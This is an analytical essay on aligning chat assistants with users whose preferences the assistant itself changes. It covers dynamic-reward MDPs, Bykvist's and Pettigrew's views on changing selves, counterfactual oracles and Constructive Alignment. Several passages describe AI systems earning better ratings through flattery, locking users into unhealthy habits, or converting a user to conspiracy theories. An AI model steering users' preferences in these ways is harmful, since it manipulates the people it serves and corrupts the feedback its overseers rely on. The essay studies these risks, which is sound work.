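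Repeated standard training can improve a model without any steering term, at least when the judge's tastes never change. Wolf and colleagues' advice to keep old judgements is harder to apply when users adapt to the model. If users preferred a value of 7 a year ago and prefer 6 now, training a reward model on both sets of judgements will set a target somewhere in between. That slows the change in what users get, but it is no reason to think the average is the right target.

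### Two influences that call for different treatment

Treutlein and Hudson see advantages in dropping the second term, whereas Gauthier and colleagues want to restore it. Their arguments are compatible because they concern different influences. A forecast can change the event it describes, and a forecaster that takes this effect into account has an incentive to bring about events that are easy to forecast. In Gauthier and colleagues' model, what people value never changes, and the language model affects only the reward model that estimates it. Taking into account how accurate judgements will correct the reward model can then bring training closer to what people value.

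A chat assistant can influence both its users and its reward model, so the slope of its long-run loss has three terms: the direct effect of changing the version, the effect through the reward model, and the effect through what users want. In principle, a developer could keep the second term and drop the third.

Gauthier and colleagues' estimated correction can't distinguish between training that follows users' preferences and training that changes them. If an answer's score rises after an update, the method assumes the reward model had underrated it. But the score may have risen because users got used to compliments and now rate complimentary answers more highly. The correction would then give such answers a further bonus, and training would reward the model for having changed its users' tastes.

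To tell whether training follows users' preferences or steers them, a developer could use judgements from people with little exposure to the model, or have people rate the same answers before and after months of using it. If the later ratings differ, the developer still has to decide which set of ratings to train the reward model on.

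## Which of a changing user's preferences should count

A stable version's users would choose it over any alternative, but that doesn't show that it is the right one to give them. This is true even if there is exactly one stable version, retraining reaches it, and nothing in training rewards the model for steering its users.

Suppose users score two versions, A and B. A positive score means they like a version, a negative score means they dislike it, and zero means they are indifferent.

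| | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Users of A | 0 | −2 |
| Users of B | 8 | 6 |

Users of A and users of B both prefer A by two points, so A is the only stable version, and retraining leads to it whichever version it starts from. But users of B like the version they have, while users of A are indifferent to theirs.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, uses the same numbers for two lives that a person might lead, and shows that two natural principles then conflict. According to the first, a life is good for someone if and only if she would like it while leading it, so B is good for her and A isn't. According to the second, one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led, so A is better for her than B. But a life that isn't good for her can't be better than one that is, so one of the principles must be wrong.

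Side-by-side comparisons can't reveal this conflict. If users of A rated both versions −20 and users of B rated both 20, every comparison would be a tie, even though users of A would hate their version and users of B would love theirs.

### A model in which the rewards change

Carroll and colleagues make the problem precise with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning. A system takes actions, each action changes the state of the world with certain probabilities, and a fixed function gives the reward. A DR-MDP has five parts:

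- S, the possible states of the outside world.
- Θ, the possible *cognitive states* of the person. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as tastes, beliefs and moods.
- A, the actions the system can take.
- T, a rule that gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the action.
- R_θ, one reward function for each cognitive state.

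The response map from earlier is a special case of a fuller model, and records only the θ people settle into under a fixed version. The fuller model can also represent how a person in one cognitive state evaluates what happens to her in another, as when she decides while sober what a bartender should do once she is drunk.

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no way of acting is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Somebody then has to decide how to combine the reward functions. Carroll and colleagues prove that once this is decided, an ordinary Markov decision process can express the result, provided its state includes the whole history. This is useful for computation, but it doesn't show how the reward functions should be combined.

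### Eight objectives and a personal trainer

In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised for the next round, or not nudge her, which leaves her tired. While tired, she gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. While energised, she gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge, even for times when she will be tired.

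With three rounds and a tired Diana at the start, the eight objectives evaluate the trainer as follows:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Always nudge | Never nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Diana's in each round | 100 | 30 |
| Final reward | Diana's at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Initial reward | Diana's at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Natural shifts | The one Diana would have had without the trainer | −300 | 30 |
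| Constrained real-time | Diana's in each round, if the trainer doesn't alter how her preferences develop | Not allowed | 30 |
| Myopic | Diana's now, for this round only | −100 | 10 |
| Privileged | One that the developer picks, here energised Diana's | 300 | −300 |
| ParetoUD | Every one that Diana could have | Not allowed | Allowed |

Diana's numbers are the same as those for Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, so any formula that uses only these numbers must give the same answer for both. Many people would side with the trainer that nudges Diana, since she will be glad of it, but Bob will be glad of his conversion too. If nudging her is right and converting him is wrong, the reason must be something the model leaves out, such as whether exercise is good for people or whether the conspiracy theories are true.

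ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues designed themselves, is the most cautious objective. Under every reward function the person could have, the system's way of acting must be at least as good as having no system. It must also be *Pareto efficient* among the ways of acting that meet this condition, meaning that no alternative is better under one reward function without being worse under another.

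In the warmth example, what people want can range from 3 without an assistant to 7 with version 8. If the developer compares each candidate with having no assistant (a warmth of 0), the rule allows versions 3 to 6. It excludes version 7 because someone who wants 3 is four points from version 7 but only three from having no assistant. If the developer compares each candidate with the current version 8, the rule allows versions 6 to 7, because present users would reject anything cooler than 6. (The ranges share only version 6 because b happens to be 0.5.) So even a rule that lets every possible self object depends on what the developer counts as doing nothing.

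### Which objectives current training resembles

Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already pursue some of these objectives without having chosen them. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time comes close to optimising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers resembles optimising final reward, because people judge an answer after it has influenced them, so flattery, a confident tone or an omitted fact can earn a better rating.

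A developer can also fit a reward model once and use it to train a system for long conversations, which resembles initial reward. The system can't change the reward model, but it may keep users from changing their preferences. Suppose Charlie endorses some unhealthy habits of thought when the developer records his preferences. A therapy chatbot trained this way may encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Refitting the reward model every few months might not fix this, because someone the system has kept in one frame of mind may sincerely ask to stay there.

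Maximising initial reward can also lead people to abandon the preferences it is based on. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises his initial reward will encourage him to become a poet and stay one, even though he loses 10 points a round by his new standards.

The length of time over which a system adds up its rewards, called its horizon, also affects whether it will change the user. Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two cognitive states who can't return to the first after leaving it. They prove that a system with a long enough horizon will move her to the second state if her average real-time reward could be higher there than it could ever be in the first.

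The warmth example gives a similar result. Suppose again that what users want moves half the remaining distance each month, and that we add up the losses on release day and at the end of each month. Version 7 has the lower total for the first eight readings, and version 4 does from the ninth onwards. So a developer who counts losses over a longer period has more reason to change what users want.

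A short horizon isn't a reliable safeguard, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks right away even though it reduces trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

In these examples, all eight objectives either risk influencing users in ways that people would object to or make the model so cautious that it often does nothing. But the examples are deliberately simple and the comparisons use idealised versions of each training method, so they don't show how often each objective would fail with real users.

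### Someone who will regret either choice

Philosophers discussed this problem before anyone applied it to AI. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) describes someone who knows she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. His 2007 paper adds a philosopher who can take a job in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life she leads. A self-consistent standard gives no answer about the marriage, as with users who want whichever version they lack, and two answers about the career, as with users who want whichever version they have.

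Bykvist would have her ask how much she would like each life while leading it. Marriage is better for her if she would be fairly content when married, despite sometimes wishing she were single, but miserable when single. It doesn't matter how she would feel about married life if she never married. In the table of versions A and B, this rule compares A's 0 with B's 6 and picks B, although both groups prefer A.

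For a developer, this supports the best-outcome reading, which scores each version by how much its own settled users like it. It counts against the unexposed and present-user readings, which let people judge a version they aren't using. It also rules out a separate penalty on dependence, unless users dislike being dependent.

The rule requires more than the comparisons developers usually collect. Bykvist suggests that liking something could mean preferring it to something you are indifferent to. A developer could approximate this by asking users to compare the assistant with having no assistant. The developer would still have to assume that a strong preference in one group of users means as much as a strong preference in another.

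A harder problem is that an assistant could score well by making people easy to please. Bykvist's argument doesn't address this, because he assumes that every preference in his examples is rational, autonomous and authentic. If flattery has made a user fond of an assistant, the developer has to decide whether that fondness counts before applying Bykvist's rule.

Bykvist accepts that more information resolves the conflict when people want something only on condition that they will go on wanting it. If a single man knew that he wouldn't enjoy being married, for example, perhaps he would stop wanting to marry. But ideals aren't conditional in this way. Someone who wants to be honest in the future wants this even if she will have stopped caring about honesty by then.

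Users' wishes about assistants vary in the same way. Someone who likes jokes from her assistant presumably wants them only while she enjoys them. But someone who doesn't want to rely on a chatbot for company may want that to hold even if she later becomes happy to do so. An early preference should therefore count for more in training the next version if it expresses an ideal. To identify these preferences, the developer could ask users whether they want a preference followed even if they later stop caring about it.

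### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, prefers a compromise. One of his examples is Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so far that she will wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Pettigrew treats such a choice as a group decision by her past, present and future selves, in which each option gets a weighted average of the values they give it. The University of Bristol's description of his project compares this to combining climate scientists' judgements about sea levels.

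According to *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post about this view, future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them. Past selves may deserve some weight too, because their sacrifices put the present self where she is.

Another of Pettigrew's examples shows how this differs from Bykvist's rule. Aneri can work in conservation, which suits her present values, or join the police, which doesn't. But police work would lead her to value conformity more, and it would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones.

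Suppose that, by her present values, conservation scores 8 and police work scores 4, but police work scores 8.2 by the values it would give her. Bykvist's rule compares 8 with 8.2, so she should choose police work. With a weighted average, she should choose conservation if her present self gets a weight of more than about 5%. Similarly, Bykvist's rule would favor an assistant that reshapes people until they are slightly more satisfied, but a weighted average would not if it gave their present selves any substantial weight.

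In the warmth example, let a be the weight on present users and 1 − a the weight on the settled users of the new version. Leaving out constants, the developer minimises

a(h − 7)² + (1 − a) × 0.25(h − 4)²

and the best version is

h = (2 + 12a) / (0.5 + 1.5a)

With a = 0 this gives the best-outcome target, 4, and with a = 1 it gives the present-user target, 7. Equal weights give 6.4. If unexposed, present and future users each get a third of the weight, the target is 4.9. The self-consistent target, 6, results only if a happens to be one-third.

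Equal weights give more than 5.5, the midpoint of 4 and 7, because future users adapt partway to whatever they get. A mistake therefore harms them less than it harms present users, whose wants are fixed. If b were 1, future users would adapt completely, and the mismatch between what they want and what they get would be the same for every version, so it would no longer affect the choice. Weighted averaging gives the least influence to the people whom a version changes most easily, and it is debatable whether they deserve less protection.

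The main objection is that ratings can't determine the weights, so somebody has to choose them. The average also assumes that the different selves express their values on a common scale. If a version made people feel more strongly about everything, its users would gain influence for that reason alone.

### Economists on tastes that consumption creates

Economists call tastes *endogenous* when the economy being studied helps to create them. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971) is an early paper on the subject. A test associated with his work treats one situation as better than another if people could move to it from the other in small steps, each an improvement by their tastes at the time.

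In the warmth example, this test selects version 6, the self-consistent one. Users of version 8 want version 7, so they would welcome a slightly cooler version, as would users of every other version above 6. Starting from version 4, the same process leads up to 6. Users of version 6 would not welcome a change in either direction.

The test has the advantage of never overriding what people want at the time, but a series of welcome steps can lead somewhere bad. When w = 3 + 1.2h, users always want more warmth than they have, so every increase is an improvement by their own standards and the steps end only at the top of the scale. With more than one trait, there may also be no consistent ranking, since Pollak's counterexample showed that people's settled choices needn't maximise any single utility function.

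George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists should treat tastes as fixed and explain apparent changes in other ways. On their account, someone who listens to a lot of music comes to enjoy it more because she has become better at appreciating it. Similarly, someone who has learned to prompt an assistant gets more out of it than a beginner does. On this view, the unexposed and present-user readings would draw on the same preferences at different levels of skill, and the experienced user would usually be the better judge.

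This fits the evidence that people learn from trying an assistant, but it applies equally to addiction, because past use can also reduce what someone gets from the same amount of use later. The developer would still have to decide which kinds of experience make a person a better judge of what is good for her.

### Old records and old versions

If no later preference is trustworthy, a developer might look for a standard that the assistant hasn't influenced. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She tells her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Her first request is a preference recorded in advance, and she meant it to bind her.

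To have such records for everyone, a developer would have to question people before their first conversation, and it is too late to do that for existing users. The records would also cover only questions that somebody thought to ask, and new users may have no view on some of them.

The main objection to a frozen record is that it doesn't distinguish manipulation from learning. In the short experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who had wanted a human listener but were given an AI rated the AI's support much more highly after trying it. Training on their earlier answers would treat this discovery as an error. A developer could update the record for ordinary tastes and keep it fixed for ideals. But people would have to say in advance which of their preferences are ideals, and some would later change their minds.

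Another option is to keep a randomly chosen group of users on an old version while everyone else upgrades. If both groups are surveyed at the same time, a change in only one group's preferences is less likely to be due to news or fashion. But the developer has to keep the old model running for years and persuade people to stay with it while others get something more capable. Those who stay will probably be unusual. People who have never used an assistant could serve as the comparison group instead, but they are few and, as noted earlier, may have avoided assistants for a reason.

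The size of such a group limits how precisely we can estimate what people want. If people's wants have a standard deviation of 2 points, we can estimate the average from 400 people to within about 0.2 points either way. For a subgroup of 25, such as pensioners who live alone, we can estimate the average only to within about 0.8 points.

Even a large, representative group wouldn't be enough to decide which preferences should count. If users of version 8 want 7 and those still on version 4 want 5, the developer can use the difference to estimate b, but not to determine which group has the better preferences.

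### What people would have wanted without AI

The natural-shifts objective uses a no-AI baseline instead of a fixed record. Suppose people are becoming lonelier, so the average want would rise from 3 to 4 over two years without any assistant. The baseline would then be 4, while a record from the start would still be 3.

This baseline is hard to estimate once most people use AI. Non-users read text that models wrote and talk to friends who use assistants. If this indirect exposure raises what non-users want by half a point, a developer that compares users with non-users will mistake the rise for natural drift. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a developer could learn how preferences change by studying many different people. Their method assumes that different people can share a cognitive state and will then change in the same way. But someone who avoids assistants because she is content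 with her friends may not respond to one as a lonely user would.

The preferences users would have had without chatbots also have no special authority, since advertising and social media would still have influenced them. A tutor or a therapy chatbot is supposed to change people in ways that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and judging it by those baseline preferences leaves out any improvement in what people want.

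### An oracle whose answer nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to keep a forecaster from taking its own influence into account, which he and Xavier O'Rorke described in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. With a *counterfactual oracle*, a random device occasionally erases the answer before anyone can read it. An automatic process later checks the erased answer against what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When people do read the answer, the oracle gets the same reward whatever it said. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

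Suppose a developer asks such an oracle what warmth users will want in six months. If the device erases the answer, the developer keeps version 8, and otherwise trains the next version on the answer. The correct answer is 7, because that is what users of version 8 will still want. It no longer depends on what the developer does with the answer, so the circularity is gone.

But 7 is the present-user target. People kept using version 8 even though none of them read the answer. To get an answer closer to 3, the developer would have to withdraw the assistant whenever the device erased an answer, and keep it unavailable until people's habits faded.

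Scored answers are also rare. If the device erases 1% of answers and each question takes six months to resolve, the oracle gets one scored answer every 50 years on average. Asking separately about 1,000 towns would give around ten scored answers each time, though people in different towns influence one another. A higher erasure rate would produce more scored answers, but the developer would lose more of the forecasts it wanted to use.

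The scored cases are artificial as well. Users who miss an update that everyone else received may resent being left out, and their answers may reflect that. Once the developer acts on a forecast of 7 by shipping version 7, users will come to want 6.5.

### Approving the change instead of the result

Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but would like to value it a little less. He knows that spending more time with his friend Gail would have this effect. His present preference for serious company counts against seeing her, but his wish to change counts in favour. Similarly, a user might prefer warm replies from an assistant but want to become less fond of them.

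The DR-MDP cannot directly represent such a view, because its reward functions evaluate actions and states of the world, not changes in preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extending the model.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build a proposal around the way preferences change. They would let a system improve a person's estimated well-being only within limits on how it may change her:

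- *Inner coherence*: it shouldn't cause lasting conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: looking back from the end of the period, she should approve of what happened.
- *Bounded influence*: it shouldn't move her preferences too far from a baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
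- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

These limits could help distinguish Diana from Bob. If the conspiracy theories are false, converting Bob to them makes his beliefs less accurate, whereas nudging Diana to exercise need not mislead her.

For bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran add up the distance between a person's preferences and the baseline in every period, and set a maximum for the total. In the warmth example, with monthly readings from release day to the end of the first year, the totals are:

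| Baseline | Total for version 4 | Total for version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone on version 8 | 22 | 5.5 |
| Withdraw the assistant | 22 | 38.5 |

With a maximum of 30, both versions pass if the baseline is version 8, but only version 4 passes if the baseline is having no assistant. Kanwal and Tran accept that the choice of baseline depends on context, and suggest a human tutor as a baseline for educational software. They also acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

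A further proposed cap is meant to limit how quickly preferences may change, but its formula limits their distance from the baseline at each moment. A cap of two points would allow a two-point shift whether it was sudden or gradual. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare preferences in each period with those in the period before.

Reflective endorsement has a more basic weakness, because the system has already changed the person who approves. After his conversion, Bob would approve of it. Pettigrew discusses a similar objection from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein to judging a nudge by whether people approve of it afterwards, which is that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

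Later approval can mislead even without manipulation. In Pettigrew's example, a woman named Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40, but if she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will most likely love her child so much that she wouldn't exchange them for any other. She would then sincerely be glad she hadn't waited, but that is a poor reason not to wait.

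The other limits in *Constructive Alignment* would catch some of these cases, and a developer could also ask for approval in advance. The developer could tell new users that warmer replies made people in a month-long trial more likely to want AI companionship, and ask whether they accept that. This protects people better than a later survey alone, but new users would have to imagine a change they haven't experienced. Existing users may trust the assistant's influence because it has been pleasant to them, so their approval may itself be a result of that influence.

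Nor does approval both before and after every change guarantee progress. Bykvist gives an example with three possible lives, which works equally well for three versions:

| Users of | Like best | Like second | Like least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | A | B |
| B | A | B | C |
| C | B | C | A |

Users of model A want to switch to model C, and after switching they still prefer C to A. They then want to switch to B, and after switching they prefer B to C. Finally, they want to switch from B to A, and after switching they prefer A to B. The developer could document that users approved of each switch both before and after it, even though the three switches together returned them to A.
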